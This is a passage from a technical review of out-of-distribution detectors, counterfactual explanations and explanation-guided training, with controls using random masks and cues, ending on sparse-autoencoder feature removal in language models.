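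The benchmark results also suggest that NNCE captures more than distance to the boundary. All three scores use the same embeddings and the same kind of normalisation, but fDBD measures the distance to the boundary, NICE to a mixture of the input and a training example, and NNCE to the training example itself. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell as the measured point moved away from the boundary, from 51.42% for fDBD to 22.30% for NICE and 13.79% for NNCE. If the gains came from locating the boundary more precisely, this order should have been reversed. The order is reversed on CIFAR-10, at 23.81%, 25.80% and 29.47%, though the differences are much smaller.

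Stoica and colleagues suggest that their score may have done better on CIFAR-100 because it averages over more boundaries. But fDBD averages over just as many and did not improve comparably. Stoica and colleagues also found that their score did almost as well with 25 classes as with all of them.

A simple control would replace each nearest training example with a random example from the same class, or with the class average. If the detector did equally well, neither the boundary nor the counterfactual search would explain the gain. Also measuring the distance to training examples of the predicted class would test whether the score is mainly a variant of KNN.

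Before anyone builds on these results, the counterfactual scores should also be compared with fDBD scores from the same network. A valid counterfactual can't be closer to an image than the decision boundary is, so an image's counterfactual score should never be lower than its fDBD score. The reported averages for ordinary CIFAR-10 images are 0.14 with NICE and 0.32 with NNCE. In the idealised geometry that Liu and Qin use for their proof, an embedding at the centre of one of ten classes would have an fDBD score of 0.75. Trained networks only approximate this geometry, which may explain the low values. The low values could also mean that the code scales distances differently from the published formula, which would matter because the choice of divisor affects which inputs pass.

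### Inputs that boundary distance misses

A network can make a confident error on an input that lies far from every decision boundary. When it is highly certain that an abstract pattern is a guitar, one class score is well ahead of the others, so the raw boundary distance tends to be large. Dividing by the distance to the mean helps only if the pattern's embedding is unusually far from the mean relative to that lead. The input at $(20, 10)$ shows that it need not be.

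Counterfactual distance can also fail to flag unseen classes that resemble known ones. Suppose the toy classifier receives an image of a donkey on grass. Its first feature measures only how cow-like or camel-like a shape is, so the donkey's features might be $(1.9, 1.1)$. The normalised boundary distance would then be 0.92, higher than for the ordinary cow. No detector that uses only these two features could tell the donkey from a cow, because separating cows from camels didn't require a feature for donkeys.

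*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that all detectors built on the embeddings or class scores of an ordinary classifier test whether an input produces unusual features or an uncertain prediction, rather than whether it comes from a different distribution. The classifier's features may also lack the information needed to distinguish the two distributions.

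In experiments, OOD inputs are also hard to detect when their classes resemble the training classes. Stoica and colleagues trained a small network on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and used 6 to 9 as OOD inputs. The detector accepted 44.26% of the unseen digits at the usual threshold, with an AUROC of 89.20%. On ImageNet-200, every detector they tested did worst on SSB-hard, a collection of classes chosen for their similarity to ImageNet's. Using the highest predicted probability as the score gave an FPR95 of 66.09% on SSB-hard, which was better than both fDBD and NNCE.

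Boundary distance can also wrongly flag inputs that the classifier still handles well, such as the cow at $(2, -1)$. Liu and Qin tested a mild version of this by adding noise, blur and similar corruptions to the in-distribution CIFAR-10 images, which the detector was still supposed to accept. fDBD's average AUROC fell from 94.2% to 91.9% at the lowest severity and to 90.9% at the next.

### Independent tests

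fDBD has had at least one thorough test by other researchers. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 detection scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broader classes, and TinyImageNet. They sorted the OOD collections into near, middle and far groups according to their similarity to the training images, as measured by a separate image-and-text model. For each group they identified the scores that did not differ significantly from the best one.

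On convolutional networks, fDBD was often among the best scores for the middle and far groups. For the near group, simpler scores computed from the network's outputs, such as the energy score and the highest class score, usually did best, which fits the difficulty with similar classes. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores were of other kinds, mainly ones that measure how much of an embedding cannot be reconstructed from the main directions of the training data. Liu and Qin had found fDBD slightly ahead of two strong alternatives on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, so the ranking may depend on the dataset as well as the architecture.

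Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate these differences to how tightly each class's embeddings cluster and how well the clusters line up with the weights of the last layer. Scores based on boundaries or class centres did better when the clusters were tight and well aligned. The fine-tuned transformers had looser clusters. These are correlations, and the researchers suggest testing for causation by training networks with controlled degrees of clustering.

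Their comparison does not include counterfactual distance, and the only evidence for the large gain on CIFAR-100 still seems to be the experiments of Stoica and colleagues. A replication should use other architectures and report NNCE, NICE and fDBD on the same embeddings.

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) extends fDBD's use of boundary distance from image classification to language models by treating each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as a class. It reports that the internal features of hallucinated responses lie closer to the boundaries between tokens.

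### Counterfactuals that are themselves unfamiliar

A counterfactual for an OOD input may be as strange as the input itself. The closest boundary point to the remote input at $(20, 10)$ is $(8, -6)$, which is also far from any real cow or camel. Crossing the boundary there changes the classifier's answer but doesn't explain what was unusual about the input.

*Two-step counterfactual generation for OOD examples* (Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry, 2023) proposes counterfactuals that turn an unfamiliar input into a familiar one. The paper distinguishes between features that separate the known classes and features that do not, such as the background of a photograph. A far-OOD input is unusual in both kinds of feature, while a near-OOD input is unusual only in the features that separate the classes. If a classifier knows red triangles and blue circles, a purple hexagon is far-OOD. Changing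 its colour gives a blue hexagon, which is near-OOD, and then changing its shape gives a familiar blue circle. Each step shows how much one group of features contributed to the input's strangeness.

In practice, the method reduces the data to principal components, the directions of greatest variation, and divides them into the two groups by how well they predict the class. It fits Gaussian distributions to the training data for each group. It then changes the input to make first one group of components more probable, then the other.

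Keshtmand and colleagues compared the method with three standard ways of generating counterfactuals on five tabular datasets. They measured how well a detector could distinguish the counterfactuals of OOD inputs from real in-distribution data. The table gives AUROC in per cent, where a value near 100 means the counterfactuals were still recognisably OOD.

| Dataset | Two-step method | Guided by prototypes | Counterfactual instances | Contrastive explanation |
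|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 86.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Diabetes | 5.2 | 36.4 | 58.6 | 55.6 |
| Heart | 38.2 | 38.4 | 58.0 | 60.6 |
| Thyroid | 31.2 | 68.6 | 80.0 | 89.6 |
| Cardio | 91.8 | 92.4 | 89.8 | 94.6 |

On the wine data, counterfactuals from the standard methods were almost perfectly distinguishable from real data. The two-step method did better there but still produced recognisable outliers, and on the cardio data it had no clear advantage. Keshtmand and colleagues treat lower values as better, which is questionable. The ideal value is 50, which is equivalent to guessing. A value of 5.2 means the detector almost always rated the counterfactual as more typical than the real data, which can happen when a method pushes every input towards the centre of the training distribution. The measure also favours the two-step method if the detector uses the same Gaussian distributions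 that the method optimises, as seems to be the case.

Searching for the two groups of components requires a lot of computation when there are many components, and principal components describe complex data such as photographs poorly. Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2026), in *Counterfactual generation for Out-of-Distribution data*, extend the evaluation to images and again report better explanations than those from existing methods. They give the same reason for the work, that ordinary counterfactuals of OOD inputs "may themselves be OOD".

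This problem affects the three distance scores differently. An NNCE counterfactual is a real training example, so it can't be OOD, but it may be far from the boundary. NICE mixes the features of two embeddings and may create a combination that no image would produce. fDBD measures the distance to a point that may not correspond to any image. It can still work as a detector, but the point would be useless as an explanation.

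### Examples shown to users

Because NNCE counterfactuals are training examples, a detector can show them to a person deciding how to handle a flagged input. Stoica and colleagues display the closest training images of the predicted class next to the closest ones from every other class. Finding these images takes little extra work because the detector has already computed most of the distances.

In the first case, the network trained only on the digits 0 to 5 classified a handwritten 8 as a 3. The display shows that the closest 3s look rather different from the input and that the nearest 2s are closer in the embedding space. A user who sees that no row matches can conclude that the digit belongs to an unknown class. In the second case, the network misclassified an oddly written 5 as a 0. The closest training images were 5s, which looked right, so a user could recover the correct answer.

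These examples could help a person separate new classes from unusual members of known ones, which a single OOD score can't do. But they are two selected cases, and Stoica and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet measured the benefit to users. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, none of the explanations helped participants who had not been warned about spurious cues. A fair test would give one group the flagged image and its score, give another group the nearest training images as well, and compare how often each group decided correctly.

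## Training models to ignore regions marked as irrelevant

Explanation-guided training tries to correct the classifier itself, unlike the detectors above, which flag suspicious inputs. In its most common version, people mark the parts of each training input that shouldn't matter, and a penalty discourages the model from giving those parts importance.

The penalty could improve accuracy on shifted data in two ways. It could steer the model away from the marked regions and towards stable features, or it could act as regularisation, constraining the model in a way that helps no matter which regions people mark. Marking regions is worth the work only if the improvement comes from steering.

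### The loss of "Right for the Right Reasons"

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced the method usually known as RRR. They record the marks in a matrix $A$, where $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ of example $n$ should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise. This is the reverse of a guide mask, which marks the parts that a model ought to use. Let $\hat y_{nk}$ be the predicted probability of class $k$ for example $n$, let $y_{nk}$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and let $\theta$ be the model's parameters. Training then minimises

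$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2 .$$

The term without a $\lambda$ is the usual classification loss, which rewards right answers. The $\lambda_1$ term takes the gradient of the summed log probabilities with respect to each input feature, keeps only the marked features, and adds up the squares. It is zero if small changes to the marked features have no effect on the predictions. The $\lambda_2$ term is ordinary weight decay.

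Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients in irrelevant regions instead of enlarging them in relevant ones. Even a relevant feature should have a small gradient far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. They also preferred a soft penalty to deleting the marked features, because people may draw masks imprecisely.

$\lambda_1$ is hard to set because developers normally choose such values by accuracy on validation data, which often contain the same misleading cue as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the penalty and the classification loss have about the same magnitude. In most of their experiments, this meant a value of 1,000.

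### The penalty in the two-feature classifier

In the toy classifier $s = 3x_1 + 4x_2$, $x_1$ is shape and $x_2$ is background. If $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ is the predicted probability of "cow" and $w_2 = 4$ is the weight on the background, the penalised gradient is $w_2(1-2p)$. For the ordinary cow at $(2, 1)$, $p$ is almost 1, so the penalty, which is $\lambda_1$ times the squared gradient, is almost exactly $16\lambda_1$.

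Driving $w_2$ to 0 removes the penalty. With the weight on shape held at 3, the cow's score falls from 10 to 6, and its classification loss rises only from 0.00005 to 0.0025. Even with a very small $\lambda_1$, the reduction in the penalty outweighs this increase. The score of the misclassified cow on sand at $(2, -2)$ rises from $-2$ to 6.

A model can also avoid the penalty by being uncertain about everything, because the formula's factor $1-2p$ is zero when $p$ is one half. Ross and colleagues found that a network trained with too large a $\lambda_1$ did no better than random guessing. At moderate strengths, the penalty still discourages confident predictions, regardless of which regions are marked.

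Regularisation can fix the toy classifier's error even without a useful mask. Suppose we penalise the gradients of both features equally and require the ordinary cow to keep its score of 10. The classifier that meets this requirement with the smallest squared gradient is $s = 4x_1 + 2x_2$, which weights each feature in proportion to its size. A random mask that marks shape in half the pictures and background in the other half has the same effect.

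| Picture | Original | Background penalised | Both penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 1)$, cow on grass | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| $(2, -2)$, cow on sand | −2 | 6 | 4 |
| $(2, -5)$, cow in open desert | −14 | 6 | −2 |

A developer who tested only on the cow at $(2, -2)$ would see both penalties succeed and might credit the mask. The two differ only at $(2, -5)$, where the uninformed penalty fails.

### Results on artificial cues

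Ross and colleagues tested RRR on small networks with two hidden layers. For Decoy MNIST, they added a grey square to a corner of each handwritten digit. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. Without the penalty, the network classified 99.6% of training images correctly but only 55% of test images. When Ross and colleagues marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy matched the 96% that the same network reached on ordinary digits.

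They also combined two unrelated tables, one of iris flowers and one of breast-cancer measurements, so that either half was enough to predict the class. Accuracy was 92% with both halves and fell to 81% when the test data lacked the iris measurements. Networks trained with the iris features marked as irrelevant were almost exactly as accurate without those features as with them.

In a further experiment with 5 by 5 coloured images, either of two rules was enough to classify every image. In one class, the four corners were all the same colour, and three pixels in the top row were all different colours. Unpenalised networks always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, made the network switch to the top-row rule. Fifty examples were enough if every training batch included some of them. The location of the marks clearly mattered,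 because a general penalty would not favour the harder rule.

RRR can also look for alternative rules without human annotations. It trains a model, marks the features with the largest gradients, trains another model to avoid them, and repeats. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition recovered the normal accuracy. But the procedure would also discard a stable feature if the first model relied on it, so an expert still has to choose among the resulting models.

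All these cues were artificial, and the masks covered them exactly.

### X-rays with a misleading hospital or camera angle

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested several mask-based methods on medical images. They expected a model that generalises well to have attributions inside the regions an expert would use, and the results surprised them. They describe the gains from follow-up work to RRR as small on real data and much more impressive on synthetic data.

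One of the methods, GradMask, resembles RRR but penalises the gradient of the difference between two class scores, so it works only for two classes. Another, ActDiff, doesn't use attributions. It compares the network's internal activations $o$ on an image $x$ with those on a copy whose pixels outside the mask are in random order:

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\,\lVert o(x_{\text{masked}}) - o(x)\rVert_2 .$$

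If the two sets of activations are the same, the background does not influence them. An adversarial version trains a second network to tell the two sets apart and trains the classifier to make them indistinguishable. As a control, Viviano and colleagues trained a classifier on the images with shuffled backgrounds, without any additional penalty.

The first experiments used synthetic pictures in which the task was to tell one cross from two. A small box in a bottom corner indicated the right answer in training and the wrong answer in testing. An ordinary ResNet-18 learned to rely on the box and got every test image wrong. ActDiff, the adversarial method and the shuffled images all led to good accuracy. RRR and GradMask stopped the network from relying on the box, but training was unstable and never reached the best accuracy.

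The next task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two sources. In the training data, 90% of the sick patients came from one source, and in the test data the proportions were reversed. A circular mask covered the edges of the scan, where the sources differed visibly. The last task was to detect pneumonia, and the misleading cue was whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. Experts had drawn boxes around the signs of disease.

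The table gives averages over ten training runs. AUC is the same measure as AUROC, applied here to sick and healthy patients. Overlap is the area shared by the mask and the pixels scored highest by integrated gradients, divided by the total area covered by either.

| Training | AUC, heart | Overlap, heart | AUC, pneumonia | Overlap, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
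| Shuffled backgrounds | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Training with masks sometimes helped, but attribution overlap doesn't explain when. On pneumonia, ActDiff raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while overlap fell. (One passage in the paper says overlap rose slightly, but the results show a fall for all three attribution methods tested.) GradMask tied for the highest overlap on pneumonia but did no better than guessing. On the heart task, training on shuffled backgrounds gave the highest average AUC, although results varied more between runs. Using the masks to alter the training images thus worked at least as well as using them to penalise the network's gradients.

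RRR lowered performance on the heart task. The penalty doesn't seem to hurt performance in general, because RRR matched ordinary training's 0.93 when disease and hospital were not correlated. ActDiff averaged only 0.63 in that setting. On the pneumonia task without a misleading angle, no method beat ordinary training's 0.76, and ActDiff reached 0.60.

Viviano and colleagues note that a mask can't remove misleading cues inside the marked region, and that filters learned from inside the mask may also respond to similar patterns outside it. Their samples were small and the shifts large, so they call for tests in other settings before concluding that good attributions and good generalisation are unrelated. They also tuned every method and decided when to stop training using validation data with the same reversed correlation as the test data. This is a limitation because a developer who doesn't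 know how conditions will change has no such data.

### Changing the marked regions instead of penalising gradients

RRR has the weakness of gradients described earlier. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a small network trained on two-dimensional data. The network's gradient with respect to the irrelevant feature was close to zero at every training point, but its decision boundary curved between the points, so large changes in that feature still altered the answer. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

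A related proof for Gaussian processes, which make the calculation manageable, shows that even if the gradient with respect to the irrelevant feature is exactly zero at all training points, the output can still change when that feature changes. The size of the change depends on how quickly the fitted functions can vary. A gradient penalty therefore works reliably only for very smooth models, and making a model that smooth may reduce its accuracy.

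Heo and colleagues instead change the marked features during training and require the answer to stay correct:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \Big\{\ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n + \epsilon\odot m_n), y_n\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the classification loss, $m_n$ marks the irrelevant features of example $n$, $\kappa$ limits how far each one may move, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the additional term. For the toy classifier with $\kappa = 3$, the worst change to the cow at $(2, 1)$ moves its background to $-2$. The score falls to $-2$ and the loss rises from almost zero to 2.1, which pushes training strongly toward a smaller weight on the background. Unlike a gradient, this term evaluates the model at the input where it fails.

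Finding the worst change is difficult if the mask covers many features. Heo and colleagues give a linear example that uses random noise instead. It has $D$ irrelevant features, each of which reveals the target exactly, and one relevant feature with precision $K$. After training, the relevant feature has a weight of $K/(K+D)$. With $K = 10$, this is 0.91 for one irrelevant feature but only 0.10 for 90. Heo and colleagues therefore combine perturbations with the RRR penalty, which acts on every marked feature at once.

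The table shows percentage accuracy on the worst group of images. The digits task is a harder variant of Decoy MNIST in which the decoy fills half the image. In the leaf task, the misleading cue is the photo's background, and in the skin task it is a coloured patch that appears next to many harmless lesions.

| Training | Digits | Leaf disease | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
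| RRR | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| CDEP | 10.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Random noise in marked region | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Worst change in marked region | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Worst change and RRR | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

CDEP (contextual decomposition explanation penalisation) estimates the contribution of the whole marked region and trains the model to reduce it, whereas RRR uses the gradient of each pixel. Heo and colleagues got worse results with CDEP than its developers had reported, and suggest that differences in the network, dataset and accuracy measure may be responsible.

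The gradients may explain the large gain on digits. RRR reduced the gradients on the decoy but also on the digit. A variant of the perturbation method that computes guaranteed bounds on the output kept the digit's gradients large but didn't fully suppress the decoy's. Combining that variant with RRR kept the digit's gradients large and fully suppressed the decoy's.

The skin results are less encouraging when broken down by group. RRR raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% under ordinary training to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%. The combined method correctly classified 70.4% of cancers. A clinic might well prefer ordinary training because it missed the fewest cancers.

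Heo and colleagues had no shifted test set for leaves, so they replaced the backgrounds with a constant colour. They acknowledge that any method that diverts the network from the background can do well on such a test. No row in the table uses random masks, so the comparison doesn't show how much of each gain came from marking the right regions.

### Random cues in visual question answering

The best-known test with random marks comes from visual question answering, where a model answers questions about photographs. Models often answer from the question alone, because some answers are much more common for a given type of question. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this by using different answer distributions for training and testing.

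Two methods tried to make models rely on the image by adding human cues about which regions matter. HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning) ranks regions by how sensitive the correct answer is to each, and penalises differences from the human ranking. SCR (Self-Critical Reasoning) requires only a set of important regions. It penalises the model if an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does, or if the region that most influences the correct answer influences a wrong answer even more. Unlike RRR, both methods compare regions, so they can reward reliance on important regions as well as discourage reliance on others.

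HINT and SCR had published test accuracies of 46.7% and 49.5% on VQA-CPv2. UpDn, the network they build on, reaches 40.1% with ordinary training, according to *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020).

Shrestha and colleagues then trained both methods with the wrong cues. One version reversed the human scores, so the model had to look at irrelevant regions, and another gave every region a random score. The last column of the table is for VQAv2, a dataset whose answer distribution doesn't shift.

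| Training | VQA-CPv2, training data | VQA-CPv2, test data | VQAv2, validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human cues | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant cues | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, random cues | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| SCR, human cues | 75.9 | 49.1 | 61.3 |
| SCR, irrelevant cues | 75.7 | 49.2 | 59.1 |
| SCR, random cues | 70.0 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Regulariser without cues | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

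HINT improved by 8.1 percentage points with human cues and 8.0 with random cues. Drawing new random scores on every pass through the data made no difference either. The differences between cues were not statistically significant, and models trained with different cues were both right or both wrong on about 90% or more of the test questions.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to the fall in training accuracy. A model that fits the training data less closely relies less on which answers are common there, which helps if the common answers change and hurts if they don't. To test this, they added a second loss to the usual one. It ignores the image regions and trains the model to give every possible answer a score of zero, including the correct one. The model reached 48.9% accuracy with this loss applied to only 1% of the data.

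The human cues did have some effect on attributions, since HINT and SCR found relevant regions more often with them than with the other cues. But in 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's, the most influential region still wasn't among the three most relevant.

These experiments refute the claim that human cues caused the gains on this benchmark. Human cues might still help with a method that uses them better, or on a test where using them improves the score.

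### A method that fails with random cues

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) ran the same control and got the opposite result. Its method adds four terms to the usual loss, which train the model to answer correctly from the important regions alone, to be uncertain when it sees only unimportant regions, to have low attributions on unimportant regions, and to match the human scores overall.

They tested it on three datasets with shifted answers. CLEVR-XAI contains computer-generated scenes whose important objects are known exactly, while GQA and VQA-HAT use photographs. Accuracies are in per cent.

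| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.80 | 31.80 | 28.76 |
| Random regions hidden | 39.08 | 31.65 | 29.34 |
| VisFIS, human cues | 43.78 | 34.88 | 31.21 |
| VisFIS, random cues | 33.28 | 29.93 | 27.51 |

VisFIS clearly depends on correct cues. The 4.7-point gain over training with randomly hidden regions is a fairer estimate of their value on CLEVR-XAI than the 10.5-point gap between human and random cues. Hiding random regions regularises the model without giving it false information, whereas random cues train it to answer from regions that may not contain the answer, which lowers its accuracy below that of ordinary training.

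Ying and colleagues tested each term separately on CLEVR-XAI. Training the model to give unimportant regions low attributions, the term closest to RRR, reached 38.88% accuracy, no better than hiding random regions. Training its attributions to match the human scores reached 41.61%, and training it to answer from the important regions reached 40.91%. The team also re-ran HINT and SCR, which reached only 37.96% and 37.31%. With LXMERT, a larger transformer model, VisFIS raised accuracy on the shifted scenes from 73.76% to 74.83%.

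Their analysis may also explain why Viviano and colleagues learned so little from overlap with masks. An attribution is faithful if keeping or removing the regions it highlights changes the model's confidence as expected. Resemblance to the human cues was associated with correct answers among faithful attributions, but had essentially no relation to accuracy among unfaithful ones. Even so, measures of whether a model used the right regions predicted accuracy on shifted data no better than accuracy on unshifted data did.

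### Cues that point to missing objects

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that earlier tests put these methods at a disadvantage. The models receive a list of objects from a separate detector instead of the raw photograph, and the detector makes mistakes. If a question is about a cow that the detector missed, no cue can direct the model to the cow. The list included all the objects needed to answer the question for only 30% of the GQA training questions and 26% of the shifted test questions.

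The cues were also imprecise. The usual procedure marks a detected object as relevant if it overlaps the right location, even if the detector has misidentified it. On average, the procedure marked 5.4 objects per question, of which only 2.6 were correctly identified.

Reich and Schultz added or corrected the missing objects in the training data and tested the models on the shifted questions for which the detector had found everything. The table shows UpDn's percentage accuracy on those questions. AttAlign directly matches the model's attention weights to the human cues.

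| Method | Original objects | Corrected objects, cues by location | Corrected objects, cues by identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cues | 55.92 | 62.54 | 62.54 |
| HINT | 54.83 | 63.43 | 64.17 |
| SCR | 56.13 | 63.92 | 64.34 |
| AttAlign | 55.25 | 63.99 | 66.17 |
| VisFIS | 57.60 | 66.40 | 68.84 |

Correcting the objects improved accuracy by 6.6 points without any cues, more than any method added afterwards. When precise cues were also provided, VisFIS added another 6.3 points, but HINT and SCR added less than two.

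The experiment doesn't include random cues, so it can't show how much of the remaining gain is regularisation. Comparing the last two columns partly makes up for this, since they differ only in the quality of the cues. More precise cues added over two points for VisFIS and AttAlign, which suggests that these methods use the information. For HINT and SCR, the difference was below one point. On LXMERT, HINT lowered accuracy from 69.90% to 67.66% under the corrected conditions, and on VQA-HAT no method showed a consistent benefit.

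The reply therefore supports the idea that good cues can help, but it doesn't rescue the original results of HINT and SCR.

In a second paper, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) question whether the tests show that a model uses the right regions. UpDn answered 44.60% of the shifted GQA questions correctly, but 29.66 percentage points of that came from questions it answered without relying on the relevant objects. A method could therefore raise a model's score without teaching it to use the right regions, and a method that does teach this might not raise the score much.

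They built a harder test by editing the object list. For example, if the original answer was "cat", they replaced the cat's features with those of another animal, such as a dog, and changed the correct answer to match. UpDn's accuracy on these questions rose from 16.27% to 64.36% after training with corrected objects. Only about three points of the 64.36% came from answers that didn't rely on the relevant objects. Training on data that reliably included the relevant objects was enough to produce this improvement, without an attribution penalty.

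### Text, imperfect masks and recent controls

Similar penalties exist for marked words in text. Ying and colleagues cite a hate-speech detector trained to give less importance to the names of social groups, so that it doesn't classify text as hate speech just because it names a group. They also cite Joshi and colleagues, whose ER-Test evaluates explanation-guided text classifiers on several distribution shifts. Using several shifts makes it harder for a method to succeed merely by making the model stop relying on one misleading pattern, as happened on VQA-CPv2. A comparison with randomly marked words would still be necessary to show that the choice of words caused a gain.

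Real masks are often incomplete or wrong. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) reports that RRR performs poorly when few training images have masks, while perturbation-based methods do much better. It also examines masks corrupted by human error or automatic labelling. Corrupting masks gradually usefully extends the random-mask control. If accuracy falls steadily as the masks get worse, the model is using their content. If accuracy barely changes, the masks probably aren't responsible for the gain.

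*From Attribution to Action* (2025) comes close to a control with meaningless masks. It trains a network to produce masks along with its predictions, and compares these learned masks with masks that copy each pixel's brightness. It tests both on the four VLCS photograph collections, also used for DRE, the mask-free method discussed earlier. Brightness masks improved performance over training without guidance, but the learned masks improved it more. A bright pixel isn't necessarily relevant, so part of the gain from brightness masks may come from regularisation, although brightness can carry some information about where an object is.

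*Where Not to Learn* (2026) tests whether an attribution penalty adds anything beyond simpler uses of the same object masks. Its two controls use the masks only to remove or replace backgrounds in the training images. Average accuracy over six comparisons was 68.6% with the penalty, compared with 67.6% and 67.4% for the controls. The one-point advantage is small, and no method was best in every setting, but it suggests that the penalty can add something to the masks. On the heart X-rays, by contrast, shuffling the backgrounds did slightly better than GradMask. Neither control uses random masks, and there still seems to be no recent benchmark that runs the same penalty with both correct and random masks.

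### Which control isolates the guidance

To tell whether a gain comes from guidance or from regularisation, researchers should keep the loss and the model the same and change only where the marks are. If random masks of the same size give the same accuracy as correct ones, as random cues did for HINT and SCR, the guidance isn't responsible for the gain. Researchers should tune the penalty's strength separately for each kind of mask, since a value chosen for correct masks may be too strong for random ones.

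The random masks also have to be uninformative. Swapping masks between images conveniently keeps their sizes and shapes, but it would change nothing in the heart experiment, where every scan had the same circular mask. In photographs, objects tend to be near the centre, so a mask from another image often still covers part of the right object. Placing masks of equal area at random positions avoids both problems.

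Correct masks should beat both random masks and the best regulariser that uses no masks. The second comparison is needed because wrong marks can do harm, as they did with VisFIS, so correct masks could beat random ones without helping. It should use a shift large enough to tell the two methods apart. For the toy classifier, the cow at $(2, -2)$ would not have been enough. If correct masks pass both tests, using the same masks to alter backgrounds during training can show whether the gain requires attributions.

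## Removing unwanted internal features from language models

A mask works when a misleading cue occupies a known part of the input, like a tag in the corner of a photograph. In text, the cue often has no fixed place. A biography can reveal that its subject is a woman through a name, a pronoun or a phrase such as "mother of two", and someone would have to mark all of these in every training example. Some words also combine the cue with relevant information. "Actress" gives both a profession and a gender, so a mask can't hide one and keep the other. Other properties depend on the whole text. If a user pastes in a harmful request and asks only how many words it contains, the prompt is harmless even though it includes the entire request.

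Developers can instead edit the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. If gender corresponds to one direction in those activations, they can remove that direction wherever it occurs without marking any text.

### Directions and sparse autoencoders

Switching off single neurons is usually too crude, as the toy formula $s = 3x_1 + 4x_2$ shows. Let $x_1$ now measure how much a biography is about nursing, and let $x_2$ be positive for women and negative for men. A positive score means "nurse" and a negative score means "professor". A female nurse at $(2, 1)$ scores 10, while a male nurse at $(2, -2)$ scores $-2$ and is misclassified as a "professor".

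The network may not store these quantities in separate neurons. Suppose one neuron computes $n_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and another computes $n_2 = x_1 - x_2$. The woman's activations are then $(3, 1)$, the man's are $(0, 4)$, and the same score is $3.5n_1 - 0.5n_2$. Switching off the first neuron makes the model classify the female nurse as a "professor", and switching off the second gives the male nurse a score of 0. Gender lies along the direction $(1, -1)$. Removing the component along that direction gives $(2, 2)$ for both nurses, and both score 6.

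A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns such directions without labels. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write its decomposition of an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x}).$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the direction of one feature, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how active that feature is, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is the part the SAE does not reconstruct. Training minimises this error together with a penalty on the feature activations, so only a few features are active at once. The SAEs in their first experiments had 64 times as many features as activation dimensions, and the error accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance. To interpret a feature, a person or another model reads the texts that activate it most and gives it a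 label, such as "female pronouns".

Attribution then shows which of these features matter for a given output. Marks and colleagues define a feature's effect as the change in some measure $m$, such as the classifier's loss, when the feature's activation becomes zero. Calculating this exactly requires a new run of the model for every feature, so they estimate it from gradients:

$$m(f_i = 0) - m \approx -f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}.$$

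This estimate is gradient-times-input with the sign reversed, applied to an internal feature. For the female nurse, the estimated effect of removing gender on the score is $-1 \times 4 = -4$, which is exact because the toy model is linear. The estimate was too low in the earliest layers of a real model, so the experiments used a ten-step version of integrated gradients.

### SHIFT

Marks and colleagues used these attributions in a procedure called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming):

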